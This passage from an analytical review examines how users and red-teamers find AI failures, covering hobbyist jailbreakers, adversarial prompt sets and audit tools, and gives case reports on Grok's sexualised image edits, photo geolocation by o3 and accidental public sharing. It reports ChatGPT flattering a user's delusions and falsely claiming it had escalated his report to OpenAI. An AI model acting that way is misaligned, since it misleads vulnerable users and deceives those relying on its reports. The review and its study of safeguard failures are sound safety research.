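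The sample was also partly self-selected. The researchers invited every man who completed their questionnaire but still recruited only half as many men as women, and nobody who applied described themselves as "very conservative". Such a skew could affect what an audit reports. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) found that people from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate examples of bias as severely harmful. It found no similar pattern for marginalised racial groups.

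### Breaking language models for fun

Red teaming, a term from military exercises, means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people began doing something similar with chatbots in their spare time. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

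Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from interviews instead of testing one they already have. They defined the activity by five features: people seek a model's limits, have no malicious intent, work by hand, depend on one another's work, and accept that they don't fully understand why something works. The people they interviewed relied largely on trial and error with the wording of prompts.

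Most interviewees took part because they enjoyed it. Some described losing an hour or two trying to find out whether the model would do a particular thing. Many were also worried about misinformation, automated hacking or companies' overconfidence in their own safeguards. One wanted to show that these safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Others hoped for a job or an audience, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a pop song that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of Chaucer.

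The interviewees learned from one another on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, yet even members of a professional red team used Twitter users' discoveries when they started testing language models. These accounts fit the prediction that rare capabilities spread by demonstration and suggest that skilled testers depend on examples too.

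The knowledge was poorly organised, though. Most interviewees kept no systematic record of their prompts or the replies, and much of what the community knew was in scattered screenshots. Companies also kept updating their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, before anyone else could confirm the finding.

Inie and colleagues also distinguish failures by who intended them and who is harmed by them. A person who spends twenty messages provoking a chatbot into an insult is unlikely to be hurt by it. But if the same effort produces someone else's private data, that other person is harmed even though the user provoked the failure deliberately.

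The interviewees came from the most active participants in public discussions and from people they recommended. Most were men, and only four of the twelve practitioners who weren't men agreed to an interview. The study is therefore good evidence of why people look for failures and how they share what they find, but it can't show how common each motive is.

### From a hobby to a set of test prompts

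Red teaming has since become a standard part of testing models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of adversarial prompts. Some treated the work as open-ended exploration and others as classification, depending partly on their academic background.

These choices determine which failures a test can reveal. AdvBench, a widely used collection of 500 adversarial strings, treats harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints. A tester who sends each string separately will learn whether the model refuses it, but not what happens in a long conversation or whether an ordinary answer is dangerous for a particular user. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the specific user.

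### Helping users make useful reports

Ordinary users could fill some of these gaps, but they often need help explaining what they find. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 11 people looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text. Ten had never used such a system, and all 11 struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why. One noticed that pictures of poor people all showed the same style of dress but could not explain the problem. Worked examples helped people start, though two participants mostly tried variations on the first few they saw.

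The researchers also interviewed seven practitioners who had involved users in testing their companies' AI products. The practitioners wanted reports to state what the user had observed, why it was harmful and to whom.

The resulting website, WeAudit, lets people compare the pictures from two prompts side by side. It also keeps a history of their prompts, offers 50 worked examples and shows which subjects other users have covered. Its report form includes the practitioners' questions, and users can discuss the reports in a forum.

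Forty-five university students tried the site and submitted 164 reports. The site opened with a single prompt box, but the students spent an average of 82.6% of their time on the comparison page, and 74% of the reports involved comparisons. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing that the pictures for "Indian people" were of much better quality. Thirty-one students said the report form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms, and practitioners who read the reports found them useful.

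No group of students did the same task without the tool, so the study can't show how much the tool improved the reports. Students who viewed more worked examples reported more problems per prompt (*r* = 0.77), but more motivated students may have done more of both. Those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them.

WeAudit showed students neglected subjects, and some said this encouraged them to explore further, but 69% of the tags for affected groups were still about race or gender.

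To check the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter found the output harmful. On average, about 80% said they could. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people whose social groups were underrepresented among the workers. If so, a company that checked reports by majority vote would discard some of the harms its own staff were least likely to find.

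### Sharing the work with AI

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in conversational shopping assistants, both with and without AI agents that proposed tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The participants made the final decisions.

When participants used the agents, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. This is stronger evidence than the WeAudit study provides, because the same people worked under both conditions. But they had either all of the agents or none, so the study can't show which agents caused the increase.

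The auditors often accepted the flagged failures and draft reports with little change. This is harmless when a draft is right, but the report may then contain little of the human judgement that was the reason for involving people. The suggested tests could also narrow what auditors tried next.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners about the results. The practitioners wanted to know which areas an audit had covered and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. They also thought the auditing agents would need testing too.

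### Do users find what experts miss?

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) points out that experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, which is the main argument for user auditing. Users see effects of a system in places where experts are absent. Lam and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel, which laypeople used to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a text is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the laypeople found the problems experts had already discovered and other biases nobody had flagged.

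This comparison favours the users somewhat, because they had a tool designed for the task and could add to what experts had already found. Experts with the same tool and extra time might also have found something new.

Other studies have similar limitations. Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues noticed most of the biases the researchers had expected and some they had not, such as the absence of disabled people from wedding pictures. But the researchers had chosen the searches as exercises and had not tried to list every possible bias. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and identified several stereotypes, including portrayals of disabled people as lonely and mainly in wheelchairs. Their personal experience probably helped, but that study did not give experts the same task.

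Experts may be better at other parts of the work. After Twitter users raised suspicions about cropping, researchers measured how the results differed by race and gender. Skill also seems to help people get around a model's restrictions. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which some without technical training succeeded, but those who rated their knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often.

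There is thus good evidence that users find some failures experts have missed, but not that they are better at finding failures overall. A fair test would give both groups the same system, tools and time, then have judges assess the findings without knowing who made them. It would also count false alarms, which matter to a company that has to investigate every report.

### Harms that outside testers cannot see

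Users can also miss failures that only a comparison with other users would reveal. Married couples could discover the difference in Apple Card limits by comparing their own, but a single woman with a low limit had no spouse's limit to compare with hers. A chatbot that adapts to each person creates a similar problem, because users rarely know what it would have told somebody else.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that most audits are poorly suited to these systems. Testers usually examine a version with no memory of the user, assume that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and test only once. But a user might at first welcome food suggestions based on their culture and later find them stereotyped, a change that a single test would miss.

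Cha reports no experiment. Outside testers can partly solve the problem by using accounts with long histories. This takes time, but an account's history may matter, as it seemed to in Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts.

A chatbot could instead learn what each person considers harmful. Cha objects that people from minority groups would then have to correct the chatbot more often and reveal more about themselves to get equally good treatment.

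Even users who recognise a harm may lack a suitable way to report it. A thumbs-down button applies to one answer, but some harms develop over weeks of conversation. Companies may also fail to respond. Li and colleagues mention YouTube creators who got no reply from the company and then complained on Twitter about its treatment of LGBTQ videos.

Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, analysed 77 social media complaints about discriminatory statements by AI companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such behaviour themselves. The users' methods ranged from gentle persuasion to anger. The text box makes correcting the companion in conversation the obvious thing to do, and an apology from the companion may look like success. But the correction may not last, the company may never learn of the problem, and other users may continue to get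 similar statements, which would make the apology a false affordance.

Fan and colleagues recruited people who had already posted about their experiences. Someone who is ashamed of a relationship with a chatbot may tell nobody, so public complaints probably underrepresent the most private harms.

### People who intend harm

These studies offer little evidence about people who look for unsafe capabilities to use against others. Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming and acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to admit to crimes.

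People with harmful aims may search quite differently from hobbyists. A hobbyist can stop after one startling reply and gains attention by posting it, but a fraudster needs a method that works repeatedly and has a reason to keep it secret so that the company doesn't block it. Fraudsters may therefore search for longer, choose less striking failures and share them only with people they trust.

Malicious users can learn from public discoveries. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had received a complaint that publicising ways around a model's restrictions was making the activity more popular. Companies also learn from publicity what to fix, and these interviews can't show which effect is larger. Records of banned accounts and criminal cases could provide better evidence about malicious users, but would leave out those who avoided detection.

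## Case reports of capabilities that spread and controls that were misread

At the end of 2025, many users of X (formerly Twitter) publicly asked its chatbot to undress people in photographs, and anyone who read the replies could see that it worked. Journalists, campaigners and regulators then documented how the practice had spread. Case reports like these record real decisions by users and companies, which experiments can only imitate, but nobody controls the conditions.

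### Grok's image editing

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* describes a feature that X began to introduce in March 2025. Users could mention Grok in a comment under any post, and it would reply publicly in the same thread.

By early May, people were using this feature to alter photographs that women had posted of themselves. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted a journalist. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported that Grok responded with pictures of the women in underwear or swimwear, sometimes in the thread and sometimes through a link to a separate chat. According to Gizmodo, dozens of users appeared to be making these requests, and the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm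 after users use Grok AI chatbot* relayed a report that people in India had also been testing Grok's limits this way. The company responded quickly, and Digital Camera World found that Grok declined similar requests for images posted after 7 May.

By the end of the year, that refusal no longer worked. In late December, X introduced an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on the platform, and complaints soon followed (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, dates the surge in use to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the button. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, along with one that combined a woman's body with a rocket. Over ten minutes at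 midday on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 public requests to edit photographs so that the people in them wore bikinis.

X first limited the feature on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), when people who asked Grok for images on X began getting a reply that they needed a paid subscription. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress real people in pictures.

### Counting the images

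In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok's account had posted. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's pictures and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

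These totals include harmless pictures. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated the sexualised share:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted on 1–7 January | A random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing |
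| Method | One AI model found images of women, another judged whether images were sexual, and people checked a selection | An AI tool sorted the images, and people reviewed those that might show children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Sampling error explains very little of the gap between 41% and 65%, because in a random sample of 20,000 it is less than one percentage point either way. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Center included men and counted anyone in swimwear, while the Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative.

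The Center's estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Scaling that count up gives an estimate of about 23,000, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither estimate measures how many people were pictured without their consent. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its count could include images that people requested of themselves and images made from photographs that were already sexual. The company Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images in the stream it was watching on 31 December. According to Indicator, Copyleaks found about one a minute and called that figure conservative. The Center's broader count averages 190 a minute over 11 days.

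*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) offers some evidence about who was asking. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These percentages cover all mentions of Grok, of which about a quarter or more asked for images. Bouchaud also examined 20,000 of Grok's images, 53% of which showed people in minimal clothing, and identified public figures in only 6%, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The images were requested by 8,500 accounts, which suggests that most did not come from a small group of obsessive users.

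Most of the people harmed were not the chatbot's users, so a warning or disclaimer could protect them only by changing what users did. The Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton objected that users could have Grok alter any published photo (Fortune, 2026).

### The button, Musk, public replies and weak safeguards

Four explanations for the surge have some support, and the dates help to separate them.

| | Early May 2025 | 29–30 December | 31 December–8 January |
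|---|---|---|---|
| One-click edit button | No | Yes | Yes |
| Musk's own pictures | No | No | Yes |
| Images in public replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | Dozens of users reported | Perhaps 100,000 images of all kinds a day | About 490,000 images of all kinds a day |

The figure for 29 and 30 December is a rough inference. The Center put the total from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million, about 200,000 more than the Times counted from 31 December onwards. If the two counts are comparable, Grok posted about 100,000 images a day on those two days and fewer than 20,000 a day in the week before. A small error in either total would change these numbers a lot.

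Grok already had public replies and weak safeguards in May, when reporters found only dozens of users, so these were evidently not enough to produce millions of images within days. However, the company blocked the requests soon after the first reports, which gave the practice little time to grow, and Grok may also have been worse at editing pictures then.

The button appeared before the surge, which fits the prediction that a signifier raises harmful use. It showed everyone on X that Grok could alter a photograph, including people who then typed their requests instead of clicking. But this case does not compare the same capability with and without a signifier. Tech Brew (2026) attributes the surge to a December update of Grok's image feature, which may have changed more than the button. X's owner had also advertised the feature, and the Center could not tell which images came from the button.

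Use peaked just after Musk posted his pictures. They showed the capability to a huge audience and may also have made it seem acceptable, which Davis and Chouinard call legitimacy. But if the rough daily figures are right, use had already grown about fivefold by 29 and 30 December and grew about fivefold again after he posted, so it might have kept growing without him.

Each altered picture appeared in a public reply beneath the request that produced it, so every reader of the thread saw both what Grok could do and how to ask for it. This fits the prediction that rare capabilities spread by demonstration, and it would produce accelerating growth even if no celebrity took part.

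Grok's weak safeguards best explain why any of this was possible. Reuters reporters later sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. If those products had had a similar button and a celebrity's example to follow, users would probably have met mostly refusals.

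Tools without safeguards already existed elsewhere and had not produced anything on the scale seen with Grok. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a picture. But people had to know about that forum and go looking for it, whereas Grok was already in front of them. The safeguards probably determined whether the harm could happen, while the button, the publicity and the public replies determined how many people took part and how soon. The available counts are not enough to tell how much each of those three contributed.

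### What happened after the paywall

The paywall of 8–9 January changed who could use the feature but not what Grok would do for them. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that paying subscribers could still have Grok sexualise strangers' photographs in publicly visible replies. Yet Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly. A modest price therefore seems to have reduced public misuse even though the safeguards remained weak.

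The price may not have been the only reason. A paid account is harder to use anonymously, several governments were investigating by then, and some people had presumably tired of the joke.

Some of the activity may have moved out of public view. Tech Brew reported that the edit button still worked for people who had not paid, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. The Times had counted only what Grok's account posted on X. Its data are good evidence that fewer of these images appeared in public, which matters to the people in them, but weaker evidence that people made fewer.

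The number of public images fell while the button remained available, which suggests that the button alone was not sustaining the high volume. Free access to public replies probably mattered more by then, when most X users must have heard what Grok could do and no longer needed the button to find out.

### Did the later limits hold?

The mid-January restrictions targeted the capability itself. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X imposed a worldwide block on altered images of real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated ones where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then mostly stopped fulfilling requests for bikini pictures but still made some other revealing images. The limits did not cover Grok's app or website.

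Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it, falsely, that the people shown had not consented and, in many cases, that they were vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few attempts, the decline could easily be chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything in between. The reporters also observed that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same volume.

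Across both rounds, Grok described the request as inappropriate only seven times. Other failed attempts produced no response, a generic error or pictures of somebody else, and the reporters could not always tell why. A user who gets an error message can't know from it whether the maker disapproves of the request, and may reasonably try again.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that problems remained, but accounts of its finding differ. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) says that Grok's platform still hosted the images, while Social Media Today says that Grok was still generating them. An old image left online shows poor moderation, but it doesn't show that current safeguards fail.

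The same month, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which concluded that both the platform and the developer had broken the federal law on how businesses handle personal information. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the criticism that safeguards should have been there from the outset. The Office welcomed new measures, including sweeps to find and remove deepfakes, but asked the companies to show that the measures worked. The companies have agreed to report on this regularly, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

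Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by its update of 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case now covers only X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, without making findings on them, after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It planned another update before the end of the year and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

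### Working out where a photograph was taken

A capability can also spread without a new button. OpenAI released its o3 model in ChatGPT on 16 April 2025, and within a day people were posting examples of it working out where photos were taken. They uploaded street scenes, shopfronts and restaurant menus and asked it to play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from a picture. This posed an obvious privacy risk, because somebody could do the same with a stranger's holiday photo or a picture of the view from their window.

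Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, who reported on the trend that week, also gave some photographs to GPT-4o, the older model. GPT-4o reached the same correct answer as o3 more often than not, and took less time. In one case, o3 correctly identified a New York bar from a picture of a mounted rhino head, while GPT-4o guessed a British pub. The test was informal and used only a few pictures, so it can't establish which model was better overall, but it shows that ChatGPT users had much of the capability before the trend began.

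In Gaver's grid, it had been a hidden affordance. The new model may have helped people notice it in several ways. OpenAI had advertised o3's ability to zoom in on and crop images as it reasoned, and those visible steps make a more impressive screenshot than an answer alone. A new model also gives people a reason to experiment, as some WildChat users seemed to do when they moved to GPT-4. The posts then supplied both the idea and the wording, so others had little to do but copy them.

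Someone who assesses risk by comparing a new model with its predecessor might find only a small improvement in geolocation and conclude that little had changed, even though the number of people using the capability had risen sharply. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. A model that doesn't identify the person in an image can still cause harm by giving the address to a stalker who already knows the person's name.

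### Meta AI's Share button

In other cases, users find a control easily but misunderstand what it does. Meta released a separate app for its chatbot, Meta AI, in April 2025. The app had a public feed called Discover, where people could read one another's conversations. To put a conversation there, a user pressed "Share", saw a preview and then pressed "Post".

In June, journalists noticed conversations in the feed about medical complaints, legal trouble and family matters, some with names or home addresses. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch described people asking for help with tax evasion or for help writing a character reference for an employee facing legal trouble. Meta replied that conversations were private by default and reached the feed only if users went through several steps to share them.

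Both accounts can be true. "Share" often opens a list of friends or apps, so a person could expect to choose a recipient or think they were saving a copy. If so, the button was a false affordance, like the controls on Norman's refrigerator. The chat window also looked like private messaging, and nothing in it showed that strangers were reading the conversation afterwards.

People can misunderstand a control however many steps it has. Someone who presses a second button to confirm is agreeing to the outcome they expect, which may not be the one they get.

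Journalists inferred the misunderstanding mainly from how embarrassing the posts were. But some people post embarrassing things deliberately, and others may have invented conversations as a joke. Nobody asked a representative sample of posters what they had expected, so the proportion who shared by accident is unknown.

Meta soon added a pop-up warning users before they posted that "prompts you post are public and visible to everyone" and advising them not to share sensitive information. Unlike a permanent disclaimer, it appears when users are deciding whether to post and states what will happen if they do. To measure how much it helped, researchers would need Meta's figures on how many people turned back at the pop-up, and on how many deleted their posts soon after publishing in the periods before and after Meta added it.

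### ChatGPT links in search results

ChatGPT users had a similar problem a few weeks later. They could already share a conversation by creating a link to it. In mid-2025, the box for creating a link also offered an option to make the chat "discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches.

At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search could bring up nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some of them about people's mental health or relationships. OpenAI removed the option to make shared conversations searchable within about a day. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the option a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations. He pointed out that users had to select it, but said it gave them too many chances to share something by accident.

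Unlike Meta's button, this option came with an accurate explanation, but the explanation was in small text and helped only those who read it. The word "discoverable" may have misled users, because someone sending a link to a friend could take it to mean that the friend would be able to open it. Ticking the box changed nothing visible and the link worked the same way, so users would learn of the mistake only by searching for their own words or hearing from a stranger.

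Removing the checkbox also could not fully undo the exposure. OpenAI said it was working with search engines to remove the pages, but anyone who had already copied a conversation still had it. A warning after publication, or a delete button discovered a month later, cannot replace a clear label at the start.

The checkbox probably prevented some exposure. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button made them available to search engines without asking for the user's permission. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the reporters searched in different ways and neither company said how many links its users had created. But Grok had no such checkbox, so users who shared a link had even less chance of knowing that their conversations could appear in search results.

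### A report that ChatGPT never sent

In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times that ChatGPT had misled Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks that May, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming consequences for internet security. He repeatedly asked whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to abandon the belief after he described the ideas to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that they were very unlikely to be true.

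Brooks then told ChatGPT that it had misled him, and he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review, and later assured him more than once that it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the full transcript and published his findings that October. When he asked, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not file such a report.

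This was another false affordance, and Brooks had no practical way to detect it because a real report may also get no immediate reply. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, still found the claims convincing enough to check. The consequences could be worse than with an imaginary reminder, because a person in distress may stop looking for help once they believe somebody responsible has been told.

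Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself and received several automated messages before he reached a person. Adler recommended that companies make their chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, and that they give support teams enough resources to help. An interface could also show a reference number outside the conversation for every real report, so that users could learn not to trust a promised report without one.

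Brooks's transcript shows that ChatGPT made the false promise and kept repeating it, but not how often this happened to others. O'Brien and colleagues found false claims of ability in public logs from earlier models, so Brooks was unlikely to be the only user affected. However, those logs concerned programming, and the users were not trying to report harm.

### Launches that do not make the news

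Case reports can establish that something happened, and often in what order, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges between X users and the chatbot, found that only 0.4% of prompts were related to harassment and more than half were requests for fact checks or context. Yet the two main estimates put the sexualised share of Grok's images in early January at 41% and 65%. These figures are compatible because the first study covers all kinds of prompts, while the two estimates cover only images posted during a surge. Any one of them alone would give a reader a very misleading idea of what people do with Grok.

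The choice of cases also distorts conclusions about causes. Suppose 50 companies add an image-editing button and three of the launches end in scandal. Journalists write about those three, so anyone who studies the reports finds a button every time. The other 47 launches go unreported. Those companies may have had stronger safeguards, fewer users or better luck, and without data on them, researchers cannot tell how much a button adds to the risk.

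Some harmful launches will be missing too, because the harm stays private. The reports about Grok concentrate on images anyone could see on X, but Indicator notes that people also exchanged tips on Telegram and used the standalone app. The practice was unusually easy to count on X because it spread partly through public replies.

Outsiders can fill part of this gap by testing products before anything goes wrong, using the same requests each time. Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March 2026 for its own case, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Such tests show what a product will do for a user who asks, but not how many users would think of asking. To find that out, researchers would need the company's records of requests by day and by route (the button, a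 typed reply or the app). They could then check whether the increase of 29 December began among people who had clicked the new button, and whether the one after 31 December was larger among people who had seen Musk's pictures.
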